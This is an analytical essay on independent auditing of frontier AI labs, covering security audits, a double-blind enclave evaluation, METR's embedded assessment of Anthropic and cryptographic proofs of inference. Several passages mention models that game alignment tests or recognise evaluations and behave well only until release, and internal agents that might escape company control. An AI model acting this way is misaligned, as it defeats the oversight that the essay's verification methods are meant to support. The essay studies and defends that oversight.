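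At AAL-4, auditors would get tamper-evident logs from all relevant systems, access to any employee, and the right to inspect data centres at short notice. Several independently chosen teams would try to break in, combining small weaknesses as real attackers do. They would also attack the logging system, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to staff who reported a theft. The auditors might then tell the public, "The logs account for every copy of the weights, and no team with the resources of a well-funded gang managed to take one this year." Details of the attacks would stay in the full report.

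Even that conclusion would need care. If each realistic attack has a chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that m attempts all fail is

$$P(\text{no theft}) = (1-p)^m$$

If each attack has a 5% chance of succeeding, a lab has a 36% chance of surviving 20 test attacks and less than a 1% chance of surviving 100 real ones. A successful test attack proves that the defences are weak, but failed ones are much weaker evidence that the defences are strong, especially against foreign governments, whose abilities are hard to imitate.

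This is one of the easier claims to audit. For many years, companies have hired penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission. A lab could now commission a serious attempt to steal its weights, long before anyone can carry out a full AAL-4 audit. However, methods for checking threats specific to AI are less developed.

### The double-blind test of a Google model

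In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage described AVERI as an unusually practical think tank that would run a few pilot audits to show what was possible. It doesn't intend to become a large auditing firm. Google announced one of these pilot audits on 27 August 2026.

It addressed the narrow but common problem of keeping test questions secret from the company whose model is being tested. An evaluator who sends the questions to the company's online service lets the company see them, and they may end up in the training data of its next model. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model elsewhere, but labs are reluctant to hand over their weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights for this purpose.

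The pilot used a secure enclave, a computer whose hardware encrypts data while processing it, so even the cloud company operating the computer shouldn't be able to read the data. Google put the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, into the enclave, and AVERI added the questions. The code was supposed to run only after both sides had approved it. The non-profit OpenMined supplied the software that managed this exchange. Google couldn't see the questions or the answers, and AVERI couldn't see the weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

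The questions came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They were part of AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry group MLCommons, and covered dangers such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own secret questions about harmful content in Singapore. In an earlier project of this kind in 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used only public material, including the old GPT-2 model.

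*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the pilot as a way to make test results more trustworthy. But the technical report gives no safety score for the model. AVERI sent its findings to Google in confidence, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, MINT Research's digest of news and research. So the public learned that the method could work, but not how safe the model was.

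The pilot also relied on Google more than the full design would. The engineers couldn't rebuild the model's software entirely from open components, so AVERI had to accept some code it couldn't inspect. Google's own services signed and verified the evidence of what the enclave was running. Outsiders couldn't rebuild part of the operating system to check that it matched the published source. Trask and colleagues acknowledge all these limits, although half of the report's 30 authors work at Google.

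In the pilot, negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code took far more effort than the encryption. The researchers estimated that encryption reduces computing performance by less than 5%, based on earlier measurements by the chipmaker Nvidia. The largest models would also need many linked chips, while the pilot used one.

By the standard of the assurance levels, this was only one component of an audit. It protected a set of questions, but it didn't cover Google's decisions, security or internal use of AI. Auditors also can't tell from the enclave alone whether the model inside is the one customers use, and at AAL-2 they would have to check that separately.

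### What can go wrong when the client pays

Financial auditing is the closest large-scale precedent. An outside accountant examines a company's private records and tells investors whether its published accounts are fair. The company pays for the audit and usually chooses the accountant, which gives the accountant a reason to please the company.

Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen audited arrangements it had helped design, and it could have lost both sources of income by challenging them. The United States responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which limited such conflicts of interest and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline auditors.

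Even after the reform, PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly found auditors following checklists mechanically and paying too little attention to detail. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after years of audits. Many people also think an audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise only "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are sound. Audits of AI labs could create the same false confidence if the public heard "audited" and ignored the assurance level.

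Auditors can be sued or lose business over their mistakes. American investors can sue an accountant who certified materially false accounts in a share offering, and Andersen gave up auditing public companies after Enron. AI auditors are mostly small non-profits that one lawsuit could ruin. A lab might sue over a critical report that hurt its share price, so auditors could start to avoid the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues propose limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but warn against protection so broad that neither the lab nor the auditor would be liable for harm.

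Brundage and colleagues prefer payment arrangements that don't make auditors depend on the labs. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. A regulator could also pay from a common fund, or the industry could raise a levy. Evidence on how well these arrangements work is thin, and they don't choose among them. MINT Research reports that AVERI took no payment for the Google pilot, and Brundage has since suggested that labs could pay for audits without selecting the auditor. Taking that choice away from labs seems the most important change, because an auditor has much less reason to please a client that can't deny it the next contract.

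The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to handle accreditation and funding. It notes that AI safety claims still depend on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose.

Auditors also need oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would check them, in response to a White House agreement with AI companies. Her firm sells AI assessments, so she has a stake in who qualifies as an auditor. Brundage and colleagues favour a version of the PCAOB for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They want its board to include strong representation from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

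### Is the science ready for verification?

Ajeya Cotra was one of the three researchers who investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of verifying and auditing companies' claims about the risk that people lose control of AI. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine its overseers, and the companies' claims about this are too vague to prove or disprove. A model may score well on alignment tests only because it learned to game them during training.

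Cotra would rather have outsiders behave like scientists, looking for evidence on the big questions and publishing as much of it as possible. Labs could then copy safety methods that worked elsewhere, which is hard to do through private channels because sharing details with competitors is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who stand to gain much less than lab employees from moving fast, could join the argument over standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, including whether a lab has hired a friendly one, which is hard to tell from a verdict alone.

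In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) similarly recommends disclosing enough for readers to assess an evaluation's quality and, where feasible, for others to repeat it.

Cotra is right about loss of control. Brundage and colleagues themselves say that there are no generally accepted, detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. An auditor who certified a model as aligned would be giving an opinion on an unsolved scientific problem, and confidential access wouldn't make that opinion more reliable.

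Many safety claims are about ordinary facts. An auditor does not need a theory of how AI systems form goals to check whether the filters run on every platform, whether managers followed the release procedure, or whether an intruder can copy the weights. Publishing all the evidence for some of these claims would help attackers, so labs could have those claims audited confidentially and publish evidence about alignment as fully as possible. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable and that readers will still have to trust evaluators not to lie.

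### When access produces little evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises another objection, that giving evaluators access does not by itself produce evidence. Major AI companies have promised to let outside evaluators into their operations, and Brookings asks how to make the results useful.

An evaluator with excellent access can still learn little. The tests may be badly designed, or the tested version may differ from the one customers use. A deceptive model may also recognise the test and behave well only until it is released, as Apollo Research (2026) warns. A lab could then advertise months of outside testing that had produced almost no evidence about the model's dangers.

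Brundage and colleagues partly answer this objection by proposing that auditors choose their own tests, keep the questions secret, write down in advance what would count as a pass, and confirm that they are testing the deployed system. Another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the main steps. These rules would prevent much of the waste, but they wouldn't stop a model from recognising a test. Apollo Research thinks evaluators need deeper access to address that problem, including to the model's internals. The objection is therefore a reason to judge audits by their methods rather than to give auditors less access.

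Good evidence also has to affect what a company does. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a former responsible-AI lead at Meta, wants audits that do this and warns that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). An auditor can tell a board that the company's security is weak, but can't make the board fix it. Customers, insurers or regulators would have to penalize the company for ignoring the report.

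### Too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full time for organisations that specialise in evaluating frontier AI safety. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Many of these people test models and have little experience auditing companies.

If an AAL-2 audit took ten people six months, auditing ten developers once a year would take 50 person-years. A few hundred specialists could manage that, although it would take time from their research. If an AAL-3 audit needed 30 people permanently at each developer, ten developers would need 300 people, which might be everyone in the field. These staffing figures are guesses, but Brundage and colleagues also think that wide coverage is achievable only at the lower levels for now.

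They suggest training academics, bringing in accounting, law and security firms for the parts those firms understand, and automating routine checks. Shared methods would also help newcomers. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has published guidance for third-party evaluators that includes how to draw out a model's full abilities. But Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the work keeps changing because AI systems are developing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

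Demand will also grow when Illinois starts requiring annual audits of large developers in 2028. If lawmakers require more audits than qualified people can carry out, some auditors will cut corners. Brundage and colleagues therefore want regular public reports on how many auditors there are and how good their work is, so governments can raise the required level as the profession grows.

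## What happened when evaluators worked inside the labs

The best evidence on how confidential checks work in practice comes from METR, the non-profit that introduced safety frameworks, mainly from its work at Anthropic. In October 2025 METR reviewed a single Anthropic report. A year later, METR staff in Anthropic's offices found that the company's private view of its progress was less reassuring than its public one, but Anthropic kept most of the supporting evidence secret.

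### How access grew

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 acting on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could compare what the public would read with the full text. METR thought the exercise came much closer than earlier ones to the scrutiny it wanted, but warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

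In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published one review of the version from 11 February and another of a version it received on 3 March, and it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later one (METR, 2026). METR depended less on Anthropic's account than a reviewer with only the report would have, because it also drew on outside research, its own measurements of how long a software task each Claude model could handle, and early results from tests it had not yet released (METR, 2026).

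For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of whether the AI agents they use internally might start operating outside the company's control. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, so evaluators with confidential access can still give the public more than a verdict.

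METR's reviews were not always favourable. In May it examined the section of Anthropic's February risk report on how far AI can do the work of building better AI, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it, an objection that looked well founded by November.

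In the May review, much of Anthropic's case rested on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey, which the report only summarised. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying material.

### The September commitment and the October terms

Dario Amodei proposed a more permanent arrangement in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both finished models and the process that produces them. He saw this as the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic would do it whether or not its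 rivals followed, according to the passage quoted by Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun bringing independent evaluators inside the company. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that they would see material too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, such as information about computing power and training, and would share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. By then Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

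Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов (2026) gives the fullest press account of the other terms in a Ukrainian article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The six have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment. METR publishes its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them.

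Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and information about its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

Giving up the veto was a real concession. Anthropic had kept, but did not use, a veto over METR's review of the misalignment section in its August risk report. The terms are also more open in one respect than the audits Brundage and colleagues proposed, in which the board would get the full report and the public would get a summary. The right to criticise redactions matters too, because a company that cuts something merely embarrassing risks having the evaluator say so.

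But how Anthropic interprets the categories will matter more than how many there are, because a category that looks narrow can still cover a great deal. "Model architecture" could mean a diagram that only a rival would want, or almost any explanation of why one model is better than the last.

Anthropic named two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and said it was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. Repeatable tests would let a second team check the first team's work for mistakes.

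OpenAI has let METR in for shorter periods. OpenAI took part in the four-company pilot, and METR evaluated its GPT-5.6 Sol model before release. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave researchers from METR and Redwood Research six days on its premises. METR's *Updates* records that one employee from each organisation later spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Each of these projects had one task and an end date, which suits a specific question but doesn't let evaluators see whether the company behaves the same way after they leave.

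### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's largest project inside a lab so far began before Anthropic announced its new terms. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and by how much. This matters for safety because a lab whose models help build their successors could develop new generations too quickly for outsiders, or its own safety staff, to keep up.

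The work of METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined the company's internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It also saw Anthropic's measurements of each stage of training and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

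The project took two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. That is a small effort for a question this large, though METR got more data than it had expected. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not try Anthropic's unreleased models and had not asked to. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic withdrew that part of the project midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this split as one of three things to measure for the public. It includes a snapshot of the company's own figures and says that embedded evaluators would monitor such measurements. METR's November assessment gave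 no outside support for the figure on computing power.

The October terms and the November assessment differ most on redaction.

| | Terms announced on 15 October | Assessment published on 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR staff | The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly like Anthropic's own risk teams | Internal data and about fifteen interviews, with no use of unreleased models |
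| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | METR published its conclusions |
| What Anthropic could redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Any non-public information |
| What METR could say about redactions | Whether they were justified | Whether they occurred and whether findings depended on them |

METR had already been working for two months when Anthropic announced the narrower categories, which may explain the difference. If so, the November assessment is not a fair test of the new terms. The first fair test will come when Anthropic wants to redact much of an assessment and the terms don't allow it.

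### About twice as fast

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to tasks that can be clearly defined and graded. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines results from many tests into one number, which makes it possible to compare models that were run on different tests. METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

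The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models and the statistical assumptions. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. That range means a year of work could yield anywhere from about 13 months to nearly three years of progress at the old pace.

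METR got only 1.4 when it included models from other developers. It said the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models are. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Its models now score so high on many tests that the tests measure further progress poorly.

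A faster pace could have several causes. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute faster than before. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and the causes simply add up, then without AI Anthropic would be working about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR called its 80% estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on AI's share.

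The interviews suggest how AI might have this effect. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more of them with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff who voted by emoji in informal Slack polls estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A twelvefold speedup in researchers' own work doesn't make models improve 12 times faster, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for a computer to finish it.

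Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to connect the two numbers. A model's overall capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on improvements in software, such as better algorithms. Let g_c and g_s be the growth these two contributed before AI sped up the work. If total progress doubles while computing power grows no faster, software progress has to speed up by the ratio

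$$\frac{g_s'}{g_s} = 2 + \frac{g_c}{g_s}$$

where g_s′ is the new rate. If computing power used to contribute half as much as software, the ratio is 2.5, and if they contributed equally, it is 3. Cotra estimated 2.5 to 3, and widened this to between 2 and 3 to allow for doubts about the size and cause of the acceleration.

Software progress depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally, so that progress grows with the square root of each. Doubling progress through researchers' work alone would then take four times as much work, and tripling it would take nine times as much. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough guess was ten times as much work.

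Ten is close to twelve, but the match only weakly supports METR's finding, because Cotra called the guess very uncertain and the polls measured how productive people felt. The exercise still illustrates how outsiders can use the published numbers to test whether the claims fit together, though this can't replace the evidence Anthropic withheld. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, so even a colleague had to take the redacted parts on trust.

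### What Anthropic kept secret, and why

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by saying that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers speed up.

METR could at least list the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. Readers can't examine the analysis behind this finding, which is one of METR's most consequential. According to Cotra, Anthropic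 also redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but defended them, saying the details had commercial value and might teach rivals to work faster. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

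The reason for the redactions is serious, because a published recipe for faster AI research would also help careless competitors. Someone who wants the industry to slow down, as Amodei says he does, should be reluctant to hand it out. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how many Anthropic would have made for that purpose alone. The November assessment investigated how fast Anthropic's research was moving and why, and both were trade secrets. The four-company pilot probably lost much less to redaction because competitors could learn less from a report on whether agents might escape control.

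METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to put it together. METR's team was not unanimous. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, whereas a single decisive number would have required only honest reporting. Other experts would normally check that judgement by looking at the same data. Cotra had warned in September against building safety standards on opaque judgement.

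The headlines left out most of that uncertainty. AP (2026) opened its story by reporting that, according to "an independent monitoring group", Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Giving evaluators confidential access also creates more places from which a lab's secrets can be stolen. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and later probed its computer systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

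### The public and private versions of the August report

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to the company's production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

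The public sentence was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, and Anthropic had some reason to lean towards a lower figure. But the uncertainty in any such estimate is much larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. Someone who read only "not yet by a factor of 2" might have assumed the figure was 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have learned that Anthropic considered a figure above 2 plausible.

The figure of two also mattered because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The July 2026 version set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Readers could tell from the public wording that Anthropic was below two, but not how close it was.

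In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the larger assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in a filing that week for its planned sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concluded from the policy and METR's report that Anthropic had already met it.

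This episode is the best argument for confidential verification. Nobody outside Anthropic could have compared the two versions without being shown both, and readers of the public version had no reason to suspect that the private one differed. METR found a discrepancy in a sentence about safety, calculated its size, and told the public. Anthropic deserves credit for letting this unflattering finding stand, since it had the right to redact any of it.

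METR's access also produced better data. The scores of newer, unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old pace. Someone looking only at released models could argue that, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR dated each unreleased model by the day it became available to most employees, which outsiders don't normally know.

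But the correction came late. The August report described models from mid-July, and readers learned of the private wording on 5 November. If the pace of progress had doubled, the sixteen weeks between mid-July and that date brought about as much progress as thirty-two weeks at the old rate. An evaluator who reports a few months late may be describing models that the lab has already replaced internally.

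### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges objected to the embedded-evaluator plan in September, a month before Anthropic published its terms. Gyges argued that METR was too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. For these reasons, Gyges considered Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors so misleading that it looked like an attempt to evade oversight.

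METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges pointed out that the law holds accountants to a stricter standard, under which an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

One member of METR's team for the November assessment had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed the conflict and had a colleague who didn't share it review that person's work. That was a sensible precaution, but frontier labs still want to hire the people who can assess them, and an evaluator who hopes to work at a lab some day has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

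Losing Anthropic's goodwill wouldn't bankrupt METR, which lives mainly on donations and has not accepted money from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by frontier lab employees or at their direction. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million, raised over six months. But it uses a significant amount of free computing from the labs for evaluations, research and engineering, which fits awkwardly with Anthropic's own requirement that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess.

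Defenders can also point out that METR said publicly in May that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion, and in November that the company might have passed a warning threshold. Not everyone at METR had expected the November result. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who now works there, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

That record shows that METR will criticise Anthropic, but the headline finding is not a hard test of METR's independence. Amodei had argued since September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that the industry should therefore slow down. An estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled supports his case and might also please investors. A finding that Anthropic had neglected safety to move faster would have been much less welcome, and the dropped check on computing power was the part of the project most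 likely to produce such a finding.

Gyges was right that the evaluators are too few to supervise a lab, but perhaps too pessimistic about whether they can investigate one. METR lists 25 technical staff on its website, who also study other labs and develop new tests. Six people can't watch everything that happens in a frontier lab. Two and a half were enough to find the difference between the public and private reports, because they had a narrow question and employees willing to answer it. Adding SecureBio, Accenture and perhaps Hugging Face would spread the work. If Anthropic let two of the evaluators see the same evidence, they could also check one another, which would partly make up for what the public can't see.

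Anthropic can remove its evaluators, and no one has a good answer to that objection. Bank supervisors work for the government, so a bank can't remove them if it dislikes their conclusions, whereas METR needs Anthropic's permission to work there. METR has the right to criticise redactions, but it acknowledges that its willingness to do so could affect its future access to companies. If Anthropic expelled METR after a critical report, people would notice and draw their own conclusions, which is some protection, but a company can apply pressure more quietly by refusing a request or narrowing a project's scope. The public learned about the dropped check on computing power only because METR disclosed it.

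Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as necessary to get it. But he suggested that Congress ask for the full report, and he endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Lawmakers could then read what METR had read, and Anthropic could not end their access by withdrawing an invitation.

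## Technical proofs that reveal no secrets

METR can report what it found inside Anthropic, but readers have to trust METR, and METR needs Anthropic's permission to stay. For a narrow set of facts, cryptography and specialised hardware can replace some of this trust. A lab could prove that a particular model produced an answer, or that a particular program ran on a chip, without revealing the model. Brundage and colleagues listed tools of this kind in 2020, and some now work on large models, though they run slowly.

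### A fingerprint of the weights

A cryptographic commitment is a short code that ties its author to a large file. The lab combines its weights W with a secret random number r and publishes

$$c = \text{Com}(W, r)$$

The code c works like a fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly recover the weights from it, and the lab can't feasibly find different weights that give the same code. Publishing c therefore commits the lab to one exact model without showing that model to outsiders.

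The lab can also reveal part of the file later and prove that the part came from the original. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes one common method, the Merkle tree. The lab cuts the data into blocks, computes a code for each block, combines the codes in pairs, and repeats this until one code remains. To show that a block belongs to the file, the lab supplies one extra code for each level of the tree, or only 20 codes for a million blocks.

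A fingerprint alone doesn't show which model a lab uses. A lab could publish the fingerprint of a carefully tested model and serve its customers a cheaper one.

### How to prove a calculation without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof can close that gap. It convinces a checker that a calculation is correct while keeping some of the inputs secret. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, write the check as

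$$\text{Verify}(A, x, y, c, \pi) \in \{\text{accept}, \text{reject}\}$$

where A is the model's published structure, x is the prompt, y is the answer and π is the proof. If the result is "accept", then weights with fingerprint c turn x into y. The checker needs neither the weights nor a powerful computer.

It may seem odd that checking a calculation can take less work than doing it. A language model spends most of its effort multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a lab claims that multiplying P by Q gives R, and that each table has n rows and n columns. Doing the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about n³ steps. A checker can instead pick a random list of numbers v and test whether

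$$P(Qv) = Rv$$

which takes about 3n² steps. For n = 10,000, that is 300 million steps instead of a trillion. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number p, a wrong R passes with a probability of at most 1/p. Sable, a proof system that Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents, works with a prime of about 2.1 billion, and draws its random challenges from larger sets to make a lucky escape even less likely.

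The checker can see the tables in this simple test, but proof systems for AI use related methods that keep them hidden. One method, called sumcheck, reduces a claim about a huge sum to a short series of random challenges. For steps that aren't simple arithmetic, the lab uses a fixed table of correct input-output pairs and proves that every pair it used appears there. The lab derives the challenges from a code computed from its own earlier messages, so it can produce the proof without exchanging messages with the checker.

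The work falls to the lab, which has to rewrite the model in exact whole-number arithmetic and then account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues point out that AI chips are poorly suited to this because they are built for quick, low-precision arithmetic.

### From an audit to a customer's answer

Suppose a lab sells access to a private model, and an auditor wants to know how often the model gives dangerous help with biology. The numbers in this example are invented.

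1. The lab publishes the fingerprint c and the model's structure A.
2. The auditor sends 1,000 test questions. For each question xᵢ, the lab returns an answer yᵢ and a proof πᵢ. The auditor runs Verify on each and rejects any answer that fails.
3. The auditor grades the answers, with g = 1 for dangerous help and g = 0 otherwise, and calculates

$$s = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} g(x_i, y_i)$$

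If three answers were dangerous, the auditor reports that the model with fingerprint c scored 0.3%. When a customer buys an answer y to a prompt x, they receive a proof π with it. The customer finds c in the auditor's report and runs Verify(A, x, y, c, π).

If the check passes, the customer's answer came from the same weights that the auditor tested. The check would fail if a routing service had substituted a cheaper model or an intruder had altered the reply.

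The customer has to trust the auditor's questions and grading, the checking software, and the usual assumptions of cryptography, but not the lab's claim about which model answered. The lab doesn't have to trust the auditor or the customer with its weights. But the auditor has to trust the lab with the questions, a need that the secure enclave in Google's pilot with AVERI was built to avoid.

The same weights can also behave differently under different instructions. Labs often add hidden instructions to a customer's prompt, and could use stricter ones for the auditor. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a fingerprint that covers both the hidden instructions and the weights. Filters outside the model would need a separate proof.

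### What FlashProve can prove so far

On 17 May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these tools at AViD, a workshop run by the non-profits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) singled out one application, proving which version of a model is running, as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. It said real-time proofs for frontier models looked increasingly plausible, but only in the coming years.

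On 2 November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it had already promised. It built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such proofs as useful for consumers and internal security, and as a possible way to check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

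The lab first spends about 39 minutes computing the fingerprint, which covers roughly 16 million requests, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). One Nvidia H100 data-centre chip then proves about 110 tokens a second. Only one earlier system had managed to prove this model's output, and it needed 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

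That speed comes from proving 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports only 17 tokens a second for a single request, or about a minute for the longest request the system accepts. The proofs therefore suit a later audit better than a check before the customer reads the answer.

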